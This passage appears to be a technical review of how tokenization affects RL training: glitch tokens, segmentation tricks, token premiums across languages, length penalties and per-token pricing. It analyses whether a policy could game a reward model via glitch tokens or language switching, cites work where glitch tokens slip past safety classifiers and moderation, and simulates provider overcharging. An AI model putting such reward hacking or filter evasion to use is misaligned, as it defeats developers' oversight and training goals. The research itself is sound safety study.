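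Three other classifiers used Unigram from the start, and the attack never succeeded against them. Schulz and colleagues recommend such classifiers, but a classifier can resist this attack and still be poor at detecting harmful text. One of the three recognized only 36% of the harmful samples before they were altered.

None of this establishes how a safety classifier would respond if a policy's output changed only in its segmentation. Zheng and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that a classifier may be more sensitive than a model that writes a free answer, because a classifier must also give its verdict at once, as a model does on a multiple-choice question. Many reward models likewise compute their score from the network's final internal state, and Ghosh and Jyothi found that unusual segmentations made this state less useful for matching sentences with their translations. However,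 Ghosh and Jyothi's benchmarks showed larger losses on short answers than on multiple choice, and classifiers are trained differently from the chat models in both studies. A developer could test the hypothesis by re-segmenting texts that a classifier labels correctly, both at random and by searching for segmentations that change the label, and counting how many labels change.

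## Surveys of vocabularies: tokens that models barely learned

Glitch tokens are vocabulary items that rarely appeared in a model's training data. They reappear when text is re-encoded because the tokenizer produces them whenever their text appears. If a reward model scored such text too high, a policy could gain reward by writing it, even if the pipeline passes only text to the reward model.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) traces the subject to posts on the forum LessWrong about strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which caused unexpected output in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Rumbelow and Watkins named their 2023 post after that string. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case. Li, Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and got a suitable answer. When they removed one space from the question,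 the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model's answer was about curry dishes.

### Why some tokens stay untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller body of text than the model trains on. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's training data gets a token that the model is rarely trained on. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced the origins of several such tokens in StarCoder2, a code model with public tokenizer data. One document of repeated filler Latin produced several long tokens, and one file of Wordle solutions produced tokens for Swiss German dialects. Other under-trained tokens are fragments left over from merging, such as "TheNitrome", which became part of the longer token "TheNitromeFan", a username.

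Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, and the results fit this explanation:

| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Tokens that failed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | its own, from the model's training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

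Models that reused another model's tokenizer had more under-trained tokens than the original models. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The models differ in other ways too, but GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, had very few failures.

A model typically stores two vectors for each token, one for when the token appears in the input and one that determines its logit when the model predicts the next token. Each training step lowers the logits of all the wrong tokens, so training only ever lowers the logit of a token that is never the right answer. The output vectors of untrained tokens therefore come to point in a similar direction, and the model can reliably give all of them very low logits. The input vector of an unseen token gets no useful update and stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so the model learns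 nothing about what the token means when it appears in the input.

### How researchers find them

Land and Bartolo's method uses these two vectors. Where a model has separate input vectors, they rank tokens by the length of the input vector, and the shortest are the most suspicious. Where one vector serves both purposes, they compute

distance = 1 − cosine similarity (token's output vector, average output vector of tokens known to be unused).

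A small distance suggests that the token is untrained. The method then prompts the model to repeat each suspicious token, and confirms that the token is untrained if the model gives it a probability below 1% for every prompt. As a check on the shortlist, a test of all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo found 191 failures. The shortlist, which held the most suspicious 2% of tokens, contained 175 of them (92%).

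Li and colleagues searched for clusters instead. They first asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Models failed at least one task on 7,895 of the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies. The vectors of these tokens lay close together, so they built GlitchHunter, which links neighbouring tokens in a graph, groups them and narrows the groups through repeated tests. On eight open models, it found 63.20% of glitch tokens on average and needed 73.40% fewer queries than an exhaustive search.

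GlitchProber uses measurements from further inside the model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recorded attention weights and the activity of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, while a model handled a small labelled sample of tokens. They compressed these records to a few dimensions and trained a classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 across five models. In Llama 2, the two kinds of token differed most in the later layers, so an error that starts small can grow before it reaches the output.

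GlitchMiner, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the prediction:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens.

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Starting from one token, the program takes its 32 nearest neighbours and uses the gradient to estimate their entropies. These estimates are accurate only over short distances. The program tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, then continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts.

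Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens in its first 2,000 guesses, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's simple vector test and 83 for GlitchHunter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector test had found more than GlitchMiner after 1,000 guesses (664 to 568) but fewer after 2,000 (935 to 1,164). In Qwen2.5-7B, it was still slightly ahead after 2,000.

The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 among the 639 they tested. *GlitchProber* counted 6,425 in the chat version with a single repetition prompt. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) counted 4,743 with almost the same prompt, but it began the model's answer and left out 229 unsuitable tokens. Many of these tokens probably were trained and are just awkward to repeat on request.

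### Current vocabularies

The largest recent audit is *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on every token in their vocabularies, using Li and colleagues' three tasks. The models failed at least one task for between 12% and 20% of tokens.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Failed any task | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
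| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 18.4% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |

The larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones with the same vocabulary, so some of these failures probably reflect how well a model spells and counts in general. In the Qwen pair, however, the model with more parameters failed more often, so size is not the only factor. All three gaps narrow when only failures to repeat a token are included, but Qwen3.8-27B still failed to repeat 16,884 of its own tokens. Much larger models can also fail at repetition. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 685 billion parameters, to repeat "Azalera", it answered "saysay".

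Another set of tokens comes from spam. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined tokens of more than two Chinese characters. A panel of experts classed 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, as polluted in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and still used for GPT-5. Gambling accounted for 459 and adult content for 219. The shares were 1.0% for Qwen2 to Qwen3 and 0.17% for DeepSeek-V3, although a fine-tuned model labelled those tokens instead of the experts. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens of this length.

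GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, whose tokenizer splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, repeated all of them, so the phrases themselves are not hard to repeat.

These tokens differ from "SolidGoldMagikarp" because they probably appeared often in the model's training data, though in a narrow setting. On one Chinese news page in mC4, a public training dataset, the articles were normal, but a gambling phrase appeared 67 times around them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate such tokens with one another in pretraining and that the tokens rarely appear in later training, so a prompt containing one spam token can lead the model to produce others. They also estimated the extent of the spam from the order of the vocabulary, since BPE generally adds more frequent strings earlier. By this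 estimate, pages related to one adult film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. OpenAI has not published that data, so the figure is uncertain.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

Computers store a Chinese or Japanese character as several bytes, usually three. A byte-level tokenizer merges frequent bytes, ignoring where characters begin and end, so a token can contain one whole character and part of the next. These incomplete tokens are not valid text by themselves. Many surveys leave them out because asking a model to repeat half a character makes little sense.

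Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, tested incomplete tokens in pairs. In the string "サーミ能", the tokenizer puts the first two bytes of "ミ" in one token with "サー" and the last byte in another with "能". Jang and colleagues chose pairs that combined different writing systems, which are unlikely to appear in training data, and used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary. They counted a failure when a model could not reproduce the string with any of four prompts.

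| Model | Incomplete tokens in vocabulary | Failures, incomplete pairs | Failures, pairs of complete tokens | Failures, same strings split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1,224 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 1,222 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1,320 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1,307 | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 2,956 | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column uses a non-canonical segmentation, which worked better than the canonical one in four of the five models. A well-trained token can therefore cause errors when it appears next to an unfamiliar token. A list of individual glitch tokens is incomplete because some failures occur only in combinations. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 71,000 pairs of incomplete tokens.

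### Repairing a model from outside

The older repairs change the model. GlitchProber corrects abnormal activity inside the network, and GlitchCleaner adds small trained branches that switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token. Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch instead changes the input, replacing the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text.

Deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens repaired 40.7% of those tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke 6.5% of normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting the rule for the fragment also breaks up the whole word.

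GlitchPatch instead keeps the tokenizer and edits its output. For each glitch token, it lists the ways to spell the same bytes with normal tokens and ranks them by how often their parts cause errors. It then tests the eight most promising on 12 questions about repetition, spelling and length. The score for a replacement is

(failures repaired / 12) − 2 × (successes broken / original successes) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8).

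Suppose a model answers three of the 12 questions correctly with the original token. A replacement that repairs eight failures, breaks one success and adds two tokens scores 0.667 − 0.667 − 0.005, or about −0.005, so the program rejects it. If it broke nothing, it would score 0.662, well above the minimum of 0.05. The best replacement must also pass seven further questions before the program adds it to a lookup table. When the model is in use, the program only looks up token IDs in this table and swaps them.

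Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced the average failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. In the same comparison, GlitchCleaner repaired 70.7% and GlitchProber 24.6%. No normal token got worse, because the table contains only glitch tokens. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens had no alternative spelling, so the method could not repair them.

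The 85.1% figure comes from the same kinds of task that guided the search, with different wording. In tests closer to ordinary use, such as copying text and completing names in code, average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

The table applies to one version of one model, so a developer has to rebuild it after further training. This is inconvenient for a policy, which changes throughout reinforcement learning, but a reward model usually stays fixed during a run, so one table could last the whole run. The method would need a different test for a reward model, because it returns a score and cannot repeat or spell anything.

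### How reward models score single tokens

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Those based on Llama 3 had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma 2 had about 256,000.

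The models' scores differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and many of its lowest scores went to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". Both also gave low scores to some words for minority groups.

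In a second task, Christian and colleagues had the reward models rank several thousand people, things and concepts. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55. Ignoring ties, they put about 78% of pairs of items in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation with a public ranking by internet users was only 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. An answer that one reward model overrates may therefore get an ordinary score from another, which is a reason to check high-scoring responses with a second model.

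Common words tended to score higher. Christian and colleagues compared scores with word frequencies in English and found a significant positive relationship in eight of the ten models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, which could explain part of the relationship. After they accounted for how positive each word was, they found the relationship in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". The preference for common words is therefore fairly clear for "worst" and weak for "best".

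This frequency bias would work against glitch tokens, but it doesn't show how reward models treat them, because the frequencies cover English words and most glitch tokens are usernames, code fragments or pieces of words. Christian and colleagues also scored these tokens, along with control tokens and blank space, but did not analyse under-trained tokens as a group.

Rare words can still score highly. The small Gemma model's best answers included "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. The word also scored well as an answer to what the worst thing ever is, which suggests that its score does not depend much on the question. Although "sonder" is rare, nothing indicates that the model had failed to learn it.

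The highest scores that Christian and colleagues list for this Gemma model and its Llama counterpart all belong to meaningful words. In the Gemma model, the average token scored −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4, while "LOVE" scored 4.6, about seven standard deviations higher. A glitch token with an arbitrary score near the average would fall far below that. When the researchers used gradients to search for longer answers, strings of code fragments were among the lowest-scoring results. The highest-scoring results were often ungrammatical but consisted mainly of familiar words and emoji. Overrating such text is a different weakness from under-training, and is closer to the way other reward models overrate gibberish.

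### Could a policy exploit a reward model's glitch tokens?

As with unusual segmentations, a policy would have to produce a glitch token's text by chance before training could reinforce it.

A policy is unlikely to learn to write glitch tokens that its reward model overrates if the two models have the same vocabulary, because untrained tokens have low logits. Suppose a training run samples 320 million tokens and the policy gives a glitch token a probability of one in ten billion at each step. The token would appear 0.03 times on average, so most runs would never produce it. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens would exclude it. If the reward model overrated many glitch tokens, the policy would be more likely to sample one of them, but each would still need to appear repeatedly before the policy could learn to write it.

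This protection applies only to the token, because a policy could still write "SolidGoldMagikarp" in several ordinary pieces. A reward model's tokenizer would then combine them into the single token that the model barely learned. A policy with a different vocabulary may write the text this way by default. GPT-4-turbo can repeat every Chinese spam phrase that GPT-4o often cannot, which shows that such mismatches exist. Even with a shared tokenizer, differences in training data may make a string familiar to the policy but new to the reward model. A similar mismatch occurred between GPT-2 and GPT-J.

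The policy would still have to produce text containing a glitch token. Usernames and gambling advertisements rarely belong in a good answer, but some glitch tokens are more ordinary. Tang and colleagues' leading example is "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library. The model describes a game about building forts instead. A policy that writes code could easily produce such a name, and if the reward model scored it too high, training could make it more frequent.

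There is some evidence that glitch tokens affect models that screen text. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, by much of the same team (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), found that these tokens can get past safety mechanisms, and that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers and to commercial moderation systems. The team reported the problem to nine providers. However, these were deliberate attacks, and a policy would have to come across a glitch token before exploiting it, whereas an attacker can choose one directly.

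None of these studies trained a policy and checked whether it came to favour a reward model's glitch tokens. Part of the question would be easy to answer with existing data. Wu and colleagues found 1,019 glitch tokens in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the base of the small reward model that preferred "love". Looking up these tokens in Christian and colleagues' ranking would show whether any of them score unusually high as one-word answers.

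Longer answers would need a new experiment. A developer could insert each glitch token's text into ordinary responses and score every response twice, once with that text encoded as the glitch token and once with it encoded as well-trained tokens. The difference would show how much the token itself changes the score. The developer could then count how often the policy writes the highest-scoring strings before training, which would indicate whether it could find them.

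## Surveys of token counts: languages, length penalties and prices

Differences in token count can help a policy even when every part of the pipeline works correctly, whereas glitch tokens and unusual segmentations help only if some part handles them badly. A rule that counts tokens treats the same content differently depending on its language, because some languages need more tokens than others to express it. The token premium measures this difference as the number of tokens a text needs divided by the number its English translation needs.

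Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues established the measure in 2023 in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* and found premiums of up to 15. In the same year, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues connected premiums to the prices of commercial models in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*

### Current premiums

Three surveys measured premiums on different texts. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) used 120 pieces of beginners' Python help in six languages. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) used 997 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations. All three included GPT-4o's tokenizer.

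| Language | GPT-4o, Python help | GPT-4o, Declaration | GPT-4o, FLORES-200 | Qwen2.5, Declaration | DeepSeek-V3, Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | – | 1.13 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 5.15 | 2.97 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 5.32 | 2.09 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 7.52 | 3.63 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.14 | – | 4.24 | 4.49 |
| Vietnamese | – | 3.56 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 4.07 |
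| Amharic | – | 6.76 | 5.91 | 3.83 | 7.69 |
| Shan | – | – | 8.10 | – | – |

For most languages, the choice of tokenizer affects the premium more than the choice of text does. Bengali's premium on GPT-4o's tokenizer is between 1.56 and 1.72 in all three surveys, but Roy and colleagues measured 4.50 on Qwen2.5's tokenizer and 4.44 on Mistral-7B's. The highest premium in the surveys is 19.09, for Shan, a language of Myanmar, on the old tokenizer used by GPT-2 and GPT-3.

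Vietnamese is the exception, with premiums of 3.56 and 1.50 on the same tokenizer. Computers can store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate accent marks. The gap might exist because the two texts do this differently, though Câmara doesn't discuss it.

Some very low premiums are artefacts. Churchill and Skiena report that T5, an older Google model, uses only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. T5 is probably replacing whole stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token. Churchill and Skiena suggest instead that its vocabulary must contain many Chinese characters, but they count only ten three-byte characters in it, and Chinese characters normally take three bytes. Câmara found the same unknown-token problem in a Brazilian tokenizer and excluded the affected figures.

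The premiums below 1 for Chinese on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 are more credible, because these tokenizers work on bytes and never produce an unknown token. They also matter more here, since many reinforcement learning experiments use models from these two families, for which the same content takes fewer tokens in Chinese than in English.

### Why premiums differ

English dominates most tokenizers' training text, so BPE tends to merge English words into single tokens and leave words in other languages in pieces. Script alone does not determine a language's premium. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet but has a higher premium than Bengali on GPT-4o's tokenizer, and Roy and colleagues attribute this partly to Yoruba's accents and underdots.

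In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, for 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed many more tokens than others for the same content.

The differences in token counts barely changed when Arnett and colleagues trained tokenizers on parallel translations for seven languages with high counts. A mismatch between the training text and the test text had seemed to be one cause, and it was the best single predictor of token counts. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language did reduce the differences. So did letting merges cross spaces, because a ban on such merges affects languages differently depending on how often they use spaces. Models that read bytes still have the problem, since languages also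 differ in the number of bytes they need.

Technical text can have a lower premium than ordinary prose. Programmers who write in Bengali keep English error names such as "TypeError", which take the same number of tokens in both languages. In the longer tutoring texts, the Bengali premium was 1.50 overall but 1.79 in the texts written mostly in Bengali script. Mathematical reasoning contains many formulas, so its premiums are probably also closer to 1 than those in the table.

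### When a reward counts tokens

Developers often limit the length of a policy's responses. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a soft penalty that warns the policy before it reaches a hard limit. If n is the number of tokens in a response, F is the longest length free of penalty, and C is the width of the warning zone, the penalty is

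- 0, if n ≤ F
- −0.1 × (n − F) / C, if F < n ≤ F + C
- −0.1, if n > F + C.

Suppose F is 12,000 and C is 4,000. Reasoning that takes 10,000 tokens in English gets no penalty. At a premium of 1.56, the same reasoning in Bengali takes 15,600 tokens and gets a penalty of 0.09. Magistral's training gave 0.1 for the correct format and 0.9 for a correct answer, so a correct, properly formatted response would score 1.00 in English and 0.91 in Bengali.

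Ordinary GRPO can magnify this difference. Suppose eight responses to a question are all correct. Seven are in Bengali and score 0.91, and one is in English and scores 1.00. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the English response an advantage of about +2.6 and each Bengali response about −0.4. The responses differ only in language, so language determines the whole update. Magistral's training instead normalized advantages over a larger batch, where differences between right and wrong answers would usually dominate.

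A hard limit creates a stronger incentive. If generation stops at 16,000 tokens, reasoning that takes 11,000 tokens in English would need 17,160 in Bengali and would be cut off before the answer. In Magistral's scheme, a response without a properly formatted answer scores 0, so the Bengali version would lose the entire reward instead of at most 0.1. Mistral raised the penalty-free length from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens during training, which would have reduced this incentive.

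Token counts also directly affect Magistral's update, because every token in a group has equal weight. In a group with one English response of 10,000 tokens and one Bengali response of 15,600, the Bengali response has 61% of the weight. This strengthens the update's push on that response, whether towards it (positive advantage) or away from it (negative advantage).

### When a KL penalty adds up over tokens

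A KL penalty could also depend on token count if it is summed over the response. If the penalty averages 0.002 per token before multiplication by DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, the total is 0.8 for 10,000 English tokens and about 1.25 for 15,600 Bengali tokens. The difference of 0.45 is much larger than Magistral's maximum length penalty.

However, this example assumes the same average penalty per token in both languages, which may be wrong. Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.25 and the policy gives it 0.5. As a single token, the word contributes log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69, to the divergence. If the tokenizer splits the word in two and both models are certain of the second piece once they have the first, the pieces contribute 0.69 and 0. The sum is unchanged because the probabilities of the pieces multiply to give the probability of the word.

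A summed KL penalty therefore measures how far the policy's distribution over whole responses has moved from the reference model's, not the number of tokens as such. Bengali would get the larger penalty only if training had changed the policy's Bengali more than its English.

The basic GRPO objective averages the penalty over the response's tokens instead, which has the opposite effect. The split word contributes 0.69 over two tokens, or about 0.35 per token, so the average penalty is lower in languages with high premiums. Neither effect arises in Magistral's training, because Mistral removed the KL penalty. The company found that the policy moved far from the reference model even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model wasn't worth the computation.

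### Do policies switch language to save tokens?

In early reinforcement learning experiments without language constraints, Mistral often saw responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent but undesirable for users.

Saving tokens is an unlikely explanation for much of this. Russian has a premium of at least 1.37 on all six widely used tokenizers that Câmara tested, although Magistral's own was not among them. Mistral also raised the length limits to keep responses growing, and in an analysis of its smaller model, reward rose with the logarithm of length.

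To stop the mixing, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six languages and added a reward of 0.1 for language consistency. A program removed formulas and code, and a classifier identified the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer. The model received the reward if all three matched. Mistral reports that this nearly eliminated mixing while maintaining performance. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that a newer model, MAI-Thinking-1, uses a similar reward.

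The consistency reward and the maximum length penalty are both 0.1. A policy that answers a Bengali question in English to avoid the penalty therefore gains no net reward unless the switch also avoids the hard limit or improves accuracy. The reward probably doesn't prevent the occasional use of a shorter foreign word, because the classifier assigns a single language to each part.

The most detailed study of language mixing is *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and English. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese problems but only 0.6% of those to English problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mixed them in 8.8% and 0% respectively.

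The model mostly switched from Chinese to English, although Chinese takes slightly fewer tokens with Qwen2.5's tokenizer. A policy that switched mainly to save tokens would probably do the reverse. Individual words can be exceptions. For example, the model sometimes wrote "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, which takes one token, while both Chinese alternatives take two. But Li and colleagues point out that the English word is also less ambiguous, so the switch may have been for precision rather than brevity. The other patterns they describe are English technical terms, stock phrases such as "Final Answer", and a complete change of language when the model is stuck, none of which has a clear connection with token count.

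Accuracy is a better-supported explanation for language mixing. When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens in responses to Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Blocking tokens may do some harm by itself, but the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination. Mixing therefore seems to help on some problems and hurt on others.

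Li and colleagues also examined successive checkpoints of a small model trained with GRPO. The share of mixed responses rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At first, mixed responses scored 0.118 above their group's average and single-language responses 0.039 below it, so GRPO would have reinforced mixing. By step 1,200 the order had reversed, but mixing kept increasing. The sample was probably small, since every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/64. The results are consistent with the policy drifting towards mixing because mixed responses are more often correct, but they don't show that mixing made those responses correct.

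### Fewer tokens or less reasoning

A response in another language can take fewer tokens because the tokenizer encodes that language efficiently or because the model writes less. In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) instructed three reasoning models to reason about mathematics problems in seven languages other than English. DeepSeek-R1 followed the instruction most reliably, and it used fewer tokens on average in all seven languages than in English.

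A rough calculation can separate the two causes for DeepSeek-R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3. R1's relative token count equals the premium times the relative amount of text it wrote, so dividing that count by Câmara's premium for DeepSeek-V3 estimates the relative amount of text.

| Language of reasoning | Tokens, relative to English | Premium | Estimated text, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
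| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.56 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.52 |
| Korean | 0.56 | 1.55 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.92 | 2.97 | 0.31 |

For Chinese, the tokenizer could account for most of the saving. In the other languages, it used more tokens for the same text, so the model must have written much less. The estimates in the last column are probably too low for these languages, because formulas reduce the token premium in mathematical text. The direction still agrees with a direct test, in which Ahuja and colleagues translated the reasoning into English and found that it was shorter than the model's original English reasoning.

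They conclude that reasoning in other languages saves tokens without compromising accuracy. Accuracy did not change on the easiest of their four sets of problems. On the problems from a 2025 competition, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 found a correct answer in the requested language within four attempts was on average 12.5% lower in the seven languages than in English. For Korean, which saved the most tokens, it was 24.7% lower. Some of the saving may therefore come from leaving out useful reasoning.

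The pattern also varies between models. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested models in 43 languages at a fixed reasoning-effort setting. A Claude model consistently used the fewest tokens in English, and its answers tended to be longer in languages whose questions took more tokens. Thai questions took 2.71 times as many tokens as English ones, and Thai answers took 2.01 times as many. Question length and answer length were less closely related for a GPT model, so tokenization did not fully explain the length of its answers.

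Instructions and benchmarks indicate what a policy could gain, though not what training would favour. The idea that prompting in Chinese is cheaper has spread on social media, where one popular video promises programmers savings of 40%. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 50 real software problems, with task descriptions in both languages. The paper divided the prompt tokens per attempt by the share of problems solved, because failed attempts also cost money. The last column applies this formula to the paper's figures.

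| Model | Prompt tokens, Chinese / English | Solved in English | Solved in Chinese | Tokens per solved problem, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 1.28 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.09 | 36.0% | 26.1% | 1.50 |
| GLM-5 | 0.98 | 64.6% | 55.1% | 1.15 |

Chinese was more expensive per solved problem for all three models. The differences in success rates could be due to chance, since there were few problems and Ren and colleagues ran no significance tests. For MiniMax-2.7, only 39 of the 50 Chinese attempts could be evaluated. The token counts also depend on how many steps a model takes, so the first column does not measure the premium alone. Even so, the study does not support the promised savings.

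The same trade-off applies to a policy. A wrong answer in Magistral's scheme loses 0.9, so switching languages to avoid the full length penalty of 0.1 raises the expected reward only if it lowers accuracy by less than about 11 percentage points. A length penalty could therefore favour a language in which the policy reasons somewhat worse, if no consistency reward opposed it.

None of these studies trained a policy to test whether token counts cause switching. A developer could train two copies of a policy on the same problems, one with a length penalty on the raw token count and the other with a penalty on the count divided by the premium of the language used. If the first copy switched to low-premium languages more often, the token count would be the likely cause. If both switched equally often, accuracy or shorter reasoning would be better explanations.

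### Pay-per-token pricing

Commercial providers usually charge a fixed price per token, which gives them a similar incentive. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as "Dam" + "ascus". The provider could report "Da" + "ma" + "s" + "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two. The user receives the same text and cannot tell which tokens the model produced.

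One safeguard is to require the provider to disclose the model's probabilities for each token. Many providers use top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. A reported token outside this set would show that the provider had misreported the tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest segmentation that passes this check is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

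A dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest tokenization. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that splits a chosen number of tokens and checks whether the result is plausible. If it isn't, the program reports the true tokens. On 600 real prompts, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and unusually random sampling, the program could overcharge by up to 11.2% at p = 0.99, 1.8% at p = 0.95 and 0.28% at p = 0.90. These are simulations, and the researchers don't accuse any real provider of doing this.

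A different pricing rule removes the incentive. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider prices that are additive, so that each token has a price and the bill is their sum. They prove that such prices give a provider no reason to misreport the segmentation if and only if

price of a text = Σ (occurrences of a character × price of that character), over all characters.

The vocabulary contains every character as a token, so a provider can always report a text one character at a time. For a provider never to earn more by misreporting, every segmentation of a text must have the same price. Each token must therefore have the same price as its characters combined, so "Dam" must cost as much as "D", "a" and "m" together. If all characters have the same price, this means charging a fixed price per character.

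The rule removes only the incentive to misreport segmentation, so a provider could still earn more by making its model wordier. The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so it would earn less on text with few characters per token, which includes many responses in languages other than English.

The result also applies to length penalties. A penalty that counts characters is the same for every segmentation of a text, so a policy cannot reduce it by splitting the same text into different tokens. However, it would create a new preference between languages, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English for the same content. The theorem allows each character its own price, so a developer could count a Chinese character as several English letters. The developer could also scale the length limit by the premium of the question's language, which the policy cannot change. If the limit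 depended on the response's language instead, the policy could get a longer limit by switching languages.

### How far the comparison with a policy goes

The provider and the policy can both gain because someone measures tokens but cares about text. They usually benefit from opposite changes to the count, since a provider earns more from extra tokens and a policy with a length penalty gets a higher reward for using fewer. The canonical segmentation is already short, so such a policy has little to gain from splitting words differently and more to gain from writing less or changing language. A policy would benefit from longer segmentations only if the training rule favoured length, for example by weakening the update for each token of a long wrong answer.

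The provider also has an easier task than a policy. It can try many segmentations after the text is complete and report the best one without affecting the answer. A policy has to sample its tokens during generation, and each one influences everything it writes afterwards.

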